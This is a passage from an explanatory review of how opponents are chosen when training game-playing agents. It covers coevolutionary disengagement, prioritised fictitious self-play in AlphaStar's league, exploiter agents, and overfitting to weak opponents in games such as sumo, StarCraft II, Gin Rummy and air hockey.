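The two Pacman ratings in the first column differ by 607 points, which is more than the apparent benefit of replays and about 20 times the gap between the ladder and the AI agent's own choice. In AntWar, the 346-point difference in the second column is also larger than the apparent benefit of replays. In Miracle, one of the ratings with detailed replays, 1436.8, is lower than the 1461.1 with bare results.

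The rating scale exaggerates some of this variation. A program that wins every match would have an infinite Elo rating, so the researchers add one imaginary draw against an opponent of average strength. With this adjustment, a program that plays 44 equally rated opponents once each would be rated about 195 points lower with one loss than with none. Opus 5.5 also scored exactly 2703.9 on Pacman, which may be the rating for winning every match. The 607-point difference could therefore come from only a few games, and the ranks, first and fourth, are much closer than the ratings suggest.

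The order of the methods is more informative than the sizes of the gaps. If all four ways of choosing opponents were equally good, the top-four method would come last in all three games one time in 64, and some method would do so one time in 16. If replays made no difference, they would win all three comparisons one time in eight. These results are moderate evidence against practising only with the best programs, and weaker evidence that replays help. The ladder and the AI agent's own choice performed too similarly to rank.

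Yang and colleagues also had the AI agent study 128 replays of matches between the human-written programs instead of its own 128 tests. In Pacman, it reached first place either way. In AntWar, it did worse with the other programs' matches, reaching 19th place rather than fifth. In Miracle, it did better with them, reaching 15th rather than 26th, and the researchers suggest that watching other players can help an AI agent past a plateau. But in the experiment on replays and bare results, an AI agent that studied its own matches also reached 15th in Miracle, so the difference may be luck.

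## What happens when the opponent is too strong to beat?

Two agents that start out equal can still become hopelessly mismatched. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained agents to compete in a realistic 3D physics simulation. In one game, two four-legged "ants" faced each other and competed to be the first to reach a goal on the far side. Each ant trained only against the newest version of its rival. One became more skilled early in training, and the other never recovered.

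The researchers then drew each opponent at random from all the rival's earlier versions, which made training steadier and the policies more robust. An ant that has fallen behind can still beat some of those versions, so it learns from both wins and losses.

### How far back to look for opponents

Bansal and colleagues compared several ranges of checkpoints in sumo, where each agent tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. After equal amounts of practice, they matched the agents against one another. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

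| Training opponents | Humanoid: wins / losses | Ant: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Newest 20% of versions | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Newest half | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| All versions | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Ants did best against opponents drawn from the whole training history, and humanoids did best against opponents from the newest half. The researchers suggest that an untrained ant is still a good opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. Practice against the oldest humanoids was therefore too easy to teach much, which fits the p(1 − p) argument.

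But the sumo comparison does not reproduce the original mismatch, because these agents trained by self-play and their newest opponent was always their equal. Agents that faced only the newest version probably did poorly because their opponents varied too little. In Big 2, where the deal varies every game, Patwa found that the newest version was a slightly better training opponent than a pool of checkpoints.

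### A temporary reward for movement

A beginner may be unable to win even against another beginner. In the researchers' penalty shoot-out, a kicker that moves at random will almost never reach the ball and send it past the defender. If only goals earn a reward, it has nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward for basic movement, such as standing up or approaching the ball, and gradually replaced it with the reward for winning:

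reward = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × result

Agents receive the reward for winning or losing only at the last step, when the winner gets 1,000 and the loser gets −1,000. The weight α falls steadily to zero, typically over the first 10 to 15% of training.

Agents could not learn without the movement reward, but those that kept it throughout training needed more practice and lost to agents trained with the fading version. In sumo, the agents that kept it only stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. Kickers that kept it carried the ball towards the goal, which made them easy for a well-trained defender to stop.

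### When selection stops

Researchers had already studied similar mismatches in *coevolution*, where two populations of programs evolve against each other. Programs that score well leave more copies, with random mutations. In 1990, W. Daniel Hillis used this method to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Their opponents were lists of numbers that evolved to be hard to sort. Researchers often use "hosts" for the population they want to improve and "parasites" for its opponents.

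Selection depends on differences in score. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, explain that these differences disappear when every parasite beats every host, so a good host is no more likely to reproduce than a bad one. They call this *disengagement*. It resembles a GRPO group in which every attempt fails, but it can be worse because mutations keep changing the hosts and can undo earlier progress, whereas GRPO leaves the policy unchanged.

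Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this with a game in which each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Two populations of 25, hosts and parasites, started with only zeros, and each player met five random opponents per generation. Mutations favoured the parasites, because a mutated digit became a one 75% of the time in a parasite but only 50% of the time in a host.

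In a typical run, the populations were disengaged from about generation 250 to about generation 500. During that time, the hosts drifted towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75, the levels that mutation alone would produce.

### Rewarding opponents that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, *reduced virulence*, favours parasites that hosts can sometimes beat. It divides each parasite's score by the best parasite's score, which gives a number x between 0 and 1. Selection then uses the value

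f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

The researchers set λ between 0.5 and 1. A parasite gets the highest value, 1, when x equals λ.

- With λ at 1, more wins are always better, as in ordinary coevolution.
- With λ at 0.75, a parasite with three quarters of the best score gets 1. The best parasite gets 0.89, the same as one with half its score.
- With λ at 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as p(1 − p). The best parasite gets zero.

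When the researchers used a λ of 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout the run. Switching to it at generation 250 prevented the long breakdown. But in *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) found that the switch did not help populations that had already disengaged. If every parasite wins every game, the formula gives them all the same value, whatever λ is. The populations can then re-engage only through lucky mutations.

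Easier opponents can also limit how good players become. Cartlidge tested this by having a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged. Players averaged 99.1 ones with λ at 1, 94.8 with λ at 0.75 and 75.1 with λ at 0.5. A version that lowered λ only when the players' scores became too similar averaged 99.2. Players therefore did best under strong pressure to win when contests stayed close.

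Two separate populations can become unequal in strength even if neither has a built-in advantage. *Dynamically Adapting Parasite Virulence to Combat Coevolutionary Disengagement* (2008) reports that, for small populations in the same game, rewarding every victory was never the best policy.

The remedy also worked on a harder problem, evolving networks to sort 13 numbers. When parasites earned a reward for every list that a host failed to sort, the hosts did better than hosts trained on random lists only once the population size reached 100. Setting λ to 0.75 or 0.5 produced better networks, especially in small populations. Cartlidge ran each condition 30 times.

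In a matching game where hosts could specialise in either of two strategies, ordinary coevolution made them keep switching between the two. When Cartlidge and Bullock reduced virulence by setting λ to 0.5, the hosts settled on a general strategy that could beat some parasites of either kind. Reduced virulence therefore made the hosts less specialised as well as keeping the contest going.

Keeping opponents close in strength does not guarantee better players, however. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, compared a method that adjusts λ automatically with one that replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst. They tested 50 combinations of mutation biases in the game of ones, with 50 runs of each. Replacement prevented disengagement in every run for 38 combinations, while automatic adjustment did so for 12. Yet hosts reached 100 ones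 about equally often under both methods. They reached it in at least 40 runs for 20 combinations with replacement and 21 with automatic adjustment.

### Giving the expert a handicap

Handicapping the opponent gives the learner a chance to win, so its results again depend on how well it plays. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) used a series of restricted opponents in a video game where players eliminate one another with bombs. The first opponents stood still. The next moved around and dodged explosions but could not place bombs, and the last moved and placed bombs at random. The learner advanced after winning 55% of its games at each stage. It could therefore learn to hide from its own bombs before facing opponents that also placed them.

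In board games, a trainer can weaken an expert by limiting how far it searches. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained against limited search did better than those trained against the strongest search, although their labelling method favoured closer games. Limited search may also be a better handicap than random moves, which often led Epstein's program Hoyle into positions from which it learned little.

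*Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) describes a program designed to keep every game close. The first version aimed for a result as close as possible to a draw, but it lost too often. The second version looks for moves that give it the smallest possible advantage. The best variant produced nearly balanced average results across seven board games. The paper also describes AlphaDDA, which adjusts how much it searches during a game based on its estimate of how well it is doing.

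These programs may be pleasant opponents for people, but the experiments measured how balanced the games were, not how much anyone learned. This kind of balance could be a problem for a learner that uses only results, because if the opponent plays harder after a good move and eases off after a bad one, both moves may lead to the same chance of winning. The value of p(1 − p) is then at its maximum, but the learner can tell little from the results about how well it played. A handicap fixed throughout each game would avoid this.

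### Starting closer to a win

A trainer can also make wins more common by starting the learner in a favourable position. *Backplay* (2018) starts the learner near the end of an expert's game and gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning. Because the learner plays fewer moves after a late start, it is easier to tell which ones caused the result.

In Pommerman, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 otherwise, the method produced strong play from the normal starting position over five runs, while agents trained the ordinary way learned nothing of note. Starting training at random points in the expert's games also failed. The successful agent learned to "throw" bombs, which the expert never did, so it had not simply copied the expert.

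This method depends on the ending being easy enough. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) divided a level of the game into six segments and trained agents on them in forward or reverse order. The last segment contains a staircase, pipes and enemies, so agents that started there rarely finished an attempt. Their average success rate ended at 48.5%, 46 percentage points below that of agents trained in forward order, and four of the ten runs failed almost completely. For a board game, the best starting positions would be those the learner can sometimes win from, and these may not be the closest to the end.

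### Judging each move

Feedback on individual moves can show a learner what it did well in a game it lost. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models learning chess, uses the chess program Stockfish to estimate the expected score after each legal move. If one move has an expected score of 0.20 and another 0.05, the learner will probably lose either way, but it can still learn which move is better. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes a similar reward from a neural network trained on 15 billion chess moves that Stockfish had evaluated. By contrast, a reward given only for the best move treats a small mistake and a disastrous one alike.

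However, more detailed feedback does not always improve learning. In *ChessArena* (2025), training soon collapsed when the model earned a reward only for the best move, probably because it earned one too rarely. But a continuous score for every legal move worked much worse than a reward with a few fixed levels. The researchers suggest that a chess player mainly needs to learn the few best moves, and that a model can earn partial rewards without looking for them. Bansal and colleagues' sumo agents had a similar problem when they kept earning rewards for standing up.

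### Copying a stronger player

An expert's moves can contain much more information than the result of a game. In a position with 32 legal moves, the expert's choice provides up to five bits. A win or loss provides one bit if both sides are equally likely to win, but only about 0.08 bits if the learner wins 1% of its games.

Imitation may be useful at first but not the best way to continue. In the *SPIRAL* experiments, self-play improved a model's reasoning more than imitating a larger model's winning games did, though the tests did not measure how well the model played the games.

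A learner that copies an expert may also be unprepared for positions the expert never reaches, as Hoyle was after training with a perfect player. In Othello, a learner became worse when it learned from its opponent's moves as well as its own.

### Is strength itself the problem?

In Cartlidge and Bullock's game, opponents that were too strong to beat mostly did not help learners. Hosts with about 50 ones learned nothing from parasites with about 75, because the hosts lost every game. When the populations stayed engaged, both evolved beyond these levels. So the hosts learned more from stronger opponents, as long as they could sometimes win.

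A large gap in strength matters only because the result leaves out the margin of defeat. If selection counted the margin, a host with 51 ones would score better than one with 50, even against an opponent with 100. Cartlidge points out that the task is trivial for ordinary evolution when selection can use the number of ones directly.

In backgammon too, a strong opponent held back the program that learned only from results, but not the one that also learned from the moves. A strong opponent also limits which positions the learner reaches, and better feedback cannot fix that. In AAArena, detailed replays seemed to help the AI agent, but it still did worst when it practised only against the top four programs. Researchers could separate the effects of limited feedback and limited positions by training learners against the same expert from the same varied set of positions, and giving only some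 learners feedback on every move.

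## How do training systems choose opponents of suitable strength?

A learner's saved checkpoints are an easy source of opponents, ranging from near-random beginners to its equals. The simplest training systems choose among them without using game results. Others track how often the learner beats each one and favour opponents that are hard to beat or evenly matched. The most elaborate also train extra agents to find the learner's weaknesses. In the strategy game StarCraft II, choosing saved opponents by win rate worked better than choosing them at random, though playing against the learner's newest copy mattered more. In the card game Gin Rummy, choosing by win rate made almost no difference.

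### The newest copy, or all of them

The simplest rule is to have the learner always play against its newest copy. The copy is always about as strong as the learner, so the results stay informative. But the learner can cycle through the same strategies. In DeepMind's rock-paper-scissors example, quoted by the online magazine Inverse, an agent that prefers rock gives way to a version that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again.

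*Fictitious self-play* picks the opponent from all earlier versions with equal probability, so the learner trains towards a best response to the average of its past play. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool holds one version that plays rock and three that play paper, scissors is the best reply. The learner keeps adding scissors versions until rock becomes better. As the pool grows, each run of a single move changes the pool's mix by less, and the mix approaches one third of each move.

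Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This guarantee doesn't extend to the newest version, which may still play only scissors in rock-paper-scissors. It also assumes that the learner finds a good approximation of the best response each time.

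Choosing opponents uniformly from all past versions wastes practice on weak ones. If a learner gains 50 Elo points between one saved version and the next, only the newest eight versions in a pool of 100 are within 400 points of it. It then plays 92% of its games against versions it beats more than nine times in ten. A system can drop the oldest versions, but the right cut-off varies. Bansal and colleagues' sumo agents did best when trained against either the whole history or its newest half, depending on the body they controlled.

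### Scoring the opponents

OpenAI Five, a system from 2019 for the team video game Dota 2, combined the newest version with a pool of older ones. It beat a professional team and 99.4% of the online players it faced, according to Vinyals and colleagues. OpenAI describes the rule in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. About 80% of games were against the newest version and 20% against older ones. Each older version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. When the learner beat an older version, that version's score fell:

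qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

N is the number of older versions and η is 0.01. If the learner lost, the score stayed the same. New versions entered the pool with a score equal to the highest already there.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the learner meets each opponent. A version that it meets half as often loses twice as much from its quality score per defeat. On average, each score therefore falls in proportion to the learner's win rate against that version. The differences add up, so a version that the learner beats 90% of the time soon almost disappears from practice if others win half their games. Scores never rise, so if the learner forgets how to beat an old version, that version returns to regular use only as the other scores fall.

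DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to take each other's flag. It rated each agent on its results and favoured matches that the ratings predicted would be close. This needs little data, because the system estimates only 30 ratings instead of a win rate for each of the 435 possible pairings. But a single rating per agent cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the system could treat a one-sided match as even.

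### Hard opponents or even ones

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, estimated a separate win rate against each opponent. It used *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which turns these win rates into weights. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the chance of choosing that opponent is

f(x) / (sum of f(x) over all the opponents in the pool)

Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of f:

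- Hard rule: f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ
- Even rule: f(x) = x(1 − x)

The number k sets how strongly the hard rule favours the hardest opponents. The even rule uses p(1 − p), which also measures how informative a result is. The table shows how each rule would divide a learner's games among three opponents when k is 2.

| Learner's win rate | Random choice | Hard rule: weight | Hard rule: share of games | Even rule: weight | Even rule: share of games |
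|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The hard rule was AlphaStar's default. It gives no games to opponents that the learner always beats, and it pushes the learner to beat every opponent instead of raising its average win rate. Suppose a pool contains 99 versions that the learner beats 90% of the time and one specialist that it beats 10% of the time. Random choice gives the specialist 1% of the games, and the learner loses little on average by ignoring the specialist. But a human opponent who found the same strategy could use it in every game. The hard rule gives the specialist 45% of the games, while the even rule gives it only 1% because x(1 − x) is the same at 10% as at 90%.

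The even rule suits a learner that is not ready for the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues note that concentrating on those opponents can waste games against much stronger players, so they used the even rule for struggling main agents and for some of the agents that specialised in finding weaknesses.

The hard rule can make games less informative, on average, than random choice does. In the three-opponent example, x(1 − x) averages 0.143 over the learner's games with random choice, 0.127 with the hard rule and 0.183 with the even rule. The hard rule does better when most of the pool is weak. If the learner beats each of eight opponents 99% of the time, a ninth 50% of the time and a tenth 40% of the time, the average is 0.057 with random choice and 0.244 with the hard rule.

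Both rules also need up-to-date win-rate estimates. An estimate from 100 games can have a standard error of five percentage points, and it becomes outdated as the learner changes. AlphaStar ran extra matches on separate processors to keep its estimates current.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and commands an army from one of three races while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained together for 44 days in a *league*, a shared pool to which each agent regularly added frozen copies of itself. This training created almost 900 players.

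| Type of agent | Number | Training opponents | Restarts from the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players, chosen by PFSP; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or saved copies of them | Each time it saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players, chosen by PFSP | One time in four after saving a copy |

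Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. When a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games against them, it practises against saved copies of those agents, chosen by the even rule, until it can compete. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Either kind saves a copy of itself once it wins more than 70% of its games against its targets or reaches its time limit.

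An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. It may win with one surprise attack that any prepared opponent can stop. Its saved copy stays in the pool, and the hard rule keeps matching the main agent against that copy until the agent learns a defence.

As a result, the league showed both clear progress and cycles. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, but Vinyals and colleagues also counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter. In these cycles, each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. Only about 200 cycles were made up entirely of main agents. A single rating would therefore have been a reasonable guide to matches between main agents, but a poor one for matches with exploiters.

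The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official online service. They played under anonymous accounts, so people had little chance to study them for weaknesses. Stronger evidence of robustness comes from inside the league, where the main exploiters did worse as training went on. The main agents also improved against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies.

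### What prioritised selection added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the selection rules in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. Each rule had the same limit of ten billion training steps. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents, with 11,000 games per rating. They also measured forgetting as an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

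| Choice of opponent | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random past version (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past version chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Newest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half newest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained with PFSP were rated 130 points higher than agents trained against randomly chosen opponents, which supports the idea that random choice wastes practice on weak opponents. In a more detailed comparison, the PFSP agents were also less exploitable. But agents that played only the newest version were rated 246 points higher than those trained with PFSP alone. Within a fixed amount of practice, playing a current, equal opponent therefore raised ratings more than choosing well among old ones.

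PFSP's main benefit appears when it is combined with self-play. It added only 21 points to the rating but raised the lowest win rate against past versions from 46% to 71%. An agent that played only its newest version was strong against the test opponents but lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version. The chart gives a single result for each method, so the 21-point rating difference may be noise, but the 25-percentage-point difference in the lowest win rate is less likely to be.

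A pool of checkpoints may have been more useful in Big 2 than Patwa's results suggest, because the tests did not measure how well the agents still played against older versions of themselves.

### A hundred runs of Gin Rummy

In Gin Rummy, two players hold ten cards each and take turns drawing and discarding to form runs and sets. A player can *knock*, ending the hand, when their cards outside these groups total ten points or fewer. A player with no cards left over can declare *gin* for a bonus.

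Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, carried out more than 100 training runs to find out which choices improve a small agent. They measured every agent's win rate against the same hand-written expert program, which finds the best grouping of its cards exactly, draws and discards by fixed rules, and knocks as soon as it can. The expert beat the trained agents in 70 to 99% of games.

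The expert was never a training opponent, so no agent could overfit to it by practising against it. However, the researchers used it to decide which checkpoint to keep from each run. Choosing the highest of several scores tends to select a lucky one, so the best results are slightly inflated.

Kelidari and colleagues trained their agents against opponents that became harder in three stages: a random player, then a growing pool of recent checkpoints, and finally a mixture of the pool and the agents' current selves. They list this rising curriculum among five choices that helped. When they used a pool of past versions without a schedule, training broke down after about ten million steps. The other four choices were a learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, a reward that favoured knocking, starting from a strong earlier agent, and keeping the best checkpoint instead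 of the last.

In the standard version of the curriculum, each recent checkpoint was equally likely to be the opponent. PFSP, which gave more games to the checkpoints that the agent was losing to, performed about the same. The best agent, which combined all five helpful choices, won 34.2% of 2,000 games against the expert, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. Two similar agents that trained with PFSP won 34.0%.

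Even the combined improvement was modest. The researchers' previous best agent won about 30% of its games against the expert, and the new agent won 51.4% against that older agent, barely distinguishable from an even score. Because the final recipe changed several things at once, the result also does not show how much of the gain came from the curriculum.

The choice of learning algorithm made a clearer difference. After two million steps with the same curriculum, agents won 22.5% of their games against the expert with TRPO, the more cautious algorithm, and 15.0% with PPO. TRPO takes longer per step, so this comparison gave it more computing time. Changing the network design had little effect, as did showing the learner its opponent's cards (a 24.7% win rate, compared with 25.5% without them). The researchers also tried a language model as a live opponent, but at 9 to 27 seconds per move it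 was far too slow for training.

One likely reason PFSP made no difference is that the opponents were too similar. The pool contained only recent checkpoints, and the luck of the deal keeps win rates closer to one half. After three million more steps of training, one agent beat the version it had started from in only 61% of games. Suppose a learner beats three checkpoints 50, 55 and 60% of the time. The even rule gives them 34, 34 and 33% of its games, almost the same as choosing at random. The hard rule, with k at 2, gives them 41, 33 and 26%. In AlphaStar's league, by contrast, the pool contained old players that the learner almost always beat and exploiters designed to beat it, so the weights could change its mix of opponents much more.

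### Mixing in some random choices

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, that combines the even rule with random selection. The learner played 56 games at once. In 40 it faced hand-written programs, which became harder over five phases. In the other 16 it faced opponents from a league of one strong fixed agent and up to eight of the learner's own checkpoints. When a ninth checkpoint arrived, the system usually removed the one that the learner beat most often.

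The league estimated the learner's win rate against each opponent from their last 32 games. It then gave 90% of the weight to the even rule and divided the other 10% equally, so each of the nine opponents had at least a 1.1% chance of being chosen for a game. The equal share matters because the system can update its estimate for an opponent only when the learner plays it. If the learner forgets how to beat an old checkpoint, its past wins keep that checkpoint's weight low, but an occasional random game can reveal the change. The system also moved the estimates slightly towards one half, so 32 wins in 32 games counted as 97%, and no opponent's weight fell to zero.

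Leenders and colleagues did not compare this rule with another. They compared an ordinary PPO agent with one that also learned to follow commands about its economy and army, and both agents used the same league, hand-written opponents and amount of practice.

The ordinary agent won at least 96% of its decisive games against nine of the 12 test programs. But it won only 1% against the strongest program and 55% against another strong one, neither of which it had met in training. The agent that learned to follow commands won 34% and 97% against the same two programs. Each method had only one training run, but the large gaps show that agents trained against the same opponents can differ greatly in the range of opponents they can beat. A sensible rule for choosing opponents did not make the ordinary agent robust, because the rule could select only strategies that were in the pool.

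### The cost of exploiters

Exploiters can add such missing strategies. In AlphaStar's smaller experiment, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. A measure of how well each whole league would do against the others rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

These gains required much more computation, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three types of agent significantly increases the amount needed. In the full league, each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, for a total of 384 processors over 44 days. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the processors trained agents whose only use was to improve the three main agents. The published experiments did not test giving the main agents the exploiters' share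 of the computing power, so it is unclear how much they could have improved with more practice.

Training systems can need a lot of computing power even without exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI Five, which chose opponents only from versions of itself, trained on 1,536 graphics processors and 172,800 ordinary processor cores. AlphaStar used 50,400 ordinary cores alongside its AI processors.

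Han and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with 144 graphics processors and 13,440 CPU cores. They used one race, one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

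The exploiters were the weak point. Giving them as many training steps as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, and they fell further behind as it improved. This resembles the disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock described, except that here the opponents were too weak. PFSP did not solve this problem. Han and colleagues found that it let an agent keep beating its past versions but was not enough to produce robust or new strategies, because it can only choose from existing players.

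The researchers therefore changed how exploiters start. Some began by imitating people who used a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that won 20 to 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualified, the system chose the one with the win rate closest to 50%. Starting closer to an even match gives the exploiter a realistic chance of catching up and keeps supplying the main agent with comparable opponents.

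The new league produced a wider range of strategies. After 57 days, its agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players, two of them ranked Grandmaster, the game's highest level. But the researchers had also added hand-written guidance about the game and changed the learning method during the last 15 days, so the new exploiters were not the only possible cause.

Another way to reduce computation is to train each exploiter faster. An exploiter's target is a frozen agent whose estimates of each position are available. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) use these estimates to give the exploiter feedback during the game instead of only at the end. The exploiter still receives a reward for winning, but it also receives a penalty after any move that leads to a position the target rates as good for itself. The researchers kept this penalty small because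 the target's estimates may be wrong.

They tested this in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game, with one main agent, one exploiter and two graphics processors. An exploiter had to win 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent before a copy of it joined the pool. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Two methods with hand-designed rewards, one for hitting and one for avoiding hits, produced nine in their best runs, and learning only from wins and losses produced fewer. Over about 100 hours, the new method produced 16 and learning only from wins and losses produced 13.

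The main agent trained against the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent whose exploiters had learned only from results, and at least 66% against the main agents from the other two leagues. These figures don't show how a typical run would perform, because Bairamian and colleagues chose the best of three runs for each method.

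## What do agents learn from weak or exploitable opponents?

An agent that trains against a weak opponent can raise its win rate quickly by exploiting that opponent's mistakes, but lose heavily to players who do not make them. A stronger training opponent does not reliably solve this problem. In Go, one agent learned to beat a superhuman program in 97% of games but still lost to human amateurs.

### A game for one player

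Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fixing the other players' policies turns a game into a single-player problem. The opponent's moves become part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. The optimal policy is then a best response to that particular opponent, and it exploits whatever errors that opponent makes.

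Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper against this player earns 0.25 points per game on average, always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. A learner that trains against this player should therefore end up always playing paper, and would then lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors.

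Even a small error by the opponent can make the learner as exploitable as a player can be. If the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best response is still to play paper every time, although this earns only 0.01 points per game. The problem would not show up in the learner's training results, because the training opponent never takes advantage of it.

Agents in self-play can also train against a fixed opponent for short periods. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of self-play in which two agents take turns learning, each adapting to the other's frozen policy. The paper lists overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions as well-known problems with self-play.

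### When the training opponent misses a win

Training against a weak opponent can also keep a learner from becoming good enough to beat that opponent. In *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*, Boyan (1992) trained backgammon networks by temporal-difference learning, some through self-play and others against B-HAND, a hand-written program that followed a few basic rules, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. B-HAND beat a random player 90% of the time but could almost never beat a skilled human.

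Networks trained against B-HAND improved on their initial random play but never beat B-HAND consistently. After about 80,000 games of self-play, a network with 20 hidden units beat B-HAND in eight games out of ten. Even a self-trained network with no hidden units played about as well as B-HAND. Boyan's charts cover roughly 50,000 games of training against B-HAND and up to 300,000 of self-play, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

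Boyan illustrates the likely cause with a position in noughts and crosses where the training opponent has a winning move but fails to play it. The learner does not discover that the position is a win for the player to move, so it does not learn to reach such positions or to prevent the opponent from reaching them. If the learner later finds the winning move, the opponent's next mistake in the same position lowers the learner's estimate of the position's value again. For example, if the learner always wins from the position, the opponent always loses from it, and both reach it equally often, the estimate settles near 0.5, the value of an even position, although the true value is 1.

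This happened because the network learned from both players' moves. Matthews's backgammon learner did the same and improved quickly against Pubeval, a much better player than B-HAND. Learning from an opponent's moves may therefore help when the opponent plays well and hurt when it plays badly. Boyan suggests training only on positions that arise after the learner's own moves, but notes that this would tune the network to B-HAND's particular weaknesses. He did not have time to test the idea.

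In the smaller game of noughts and crosses, training against an imperfect opponent was enough for Boyan's best network to learn to rarely lose to it. The opponent completed a line when it could, blocked when it had to and otherwise moved at random. The network won 4,780 of 10,000 games against it and lost 45. Boyan estimated that a perfect player would have won about 5,800 and lost none. Because the network was tested against the same opponent it trained with, these results don't show how it would have done against others.

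Results against a weak opponent can also be a poor measure of skill. Boyan compared two self-trained networks without hidden units. One used a single set of weights, and the other switched between 12 sets according to how the race was going. They did about equally well against B-HAND, but the second won 301 of 500 games against the first. The second had also trained for about twice as long, which may have helped. Boyan explains that B-HAND rated positions with a mostly linear formula, much as the simpler network did, so that network may have happened to predict B-HAND's moves unusually well, despite never training against it.

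### Winning 14.5 to 0.1, then losing 14.3 to 0.7

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) gives a clearer example of overfitting to an opponent. In a competition where two simulated robot arms played air hockey, the organisers gave entrants a baseline program to practise against.

Orsula trained two agents with the same learning method and settings. One played only the baseline. The other played a random opponent each episode, drawn from a pool of up to 25. The pool included the baseline when training began and gained a new copy of the learner every 1,000 episodes. The table gives average scores over 15-minute matches. Each agent played 20 matches against the baseline.

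| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained on the baseline v. baseline | 14.5–0.1 |
| Agent trained by self-play v. baseline | 6.1–0.2 |
| Agent trained on the baseline v. agent trained by self-play | 0.7–14.3 |

The self-play agent easily beat the first agent when the two met, even though the first agent had a much larger margin against the baseline. Neither had trained against the other, so neither had the advantage of a familiar opponent. The training curves would also make the first agent look better, because the self-play agent's rewards stayed flat for most of its training while its play continued to improve.

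The learning method, DreamerV3, builds a model of the game and practises on continuations that the model generates. Orsula had hoped that random variation in these continuations would prepare an agent for unfamiliar styles of play, but the result contradicted this. The model had learned only from games against the baseline, so it probably contained little information about how other opponents would behave. The comparison involves one agent of each kind, but the gap is far too large to be explained by luck in the matches themselves.

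In the SPIRAL experiments, language models that trained against fixed opponents showed a milder version of the same problem.

### Measuring familiarity with a partner

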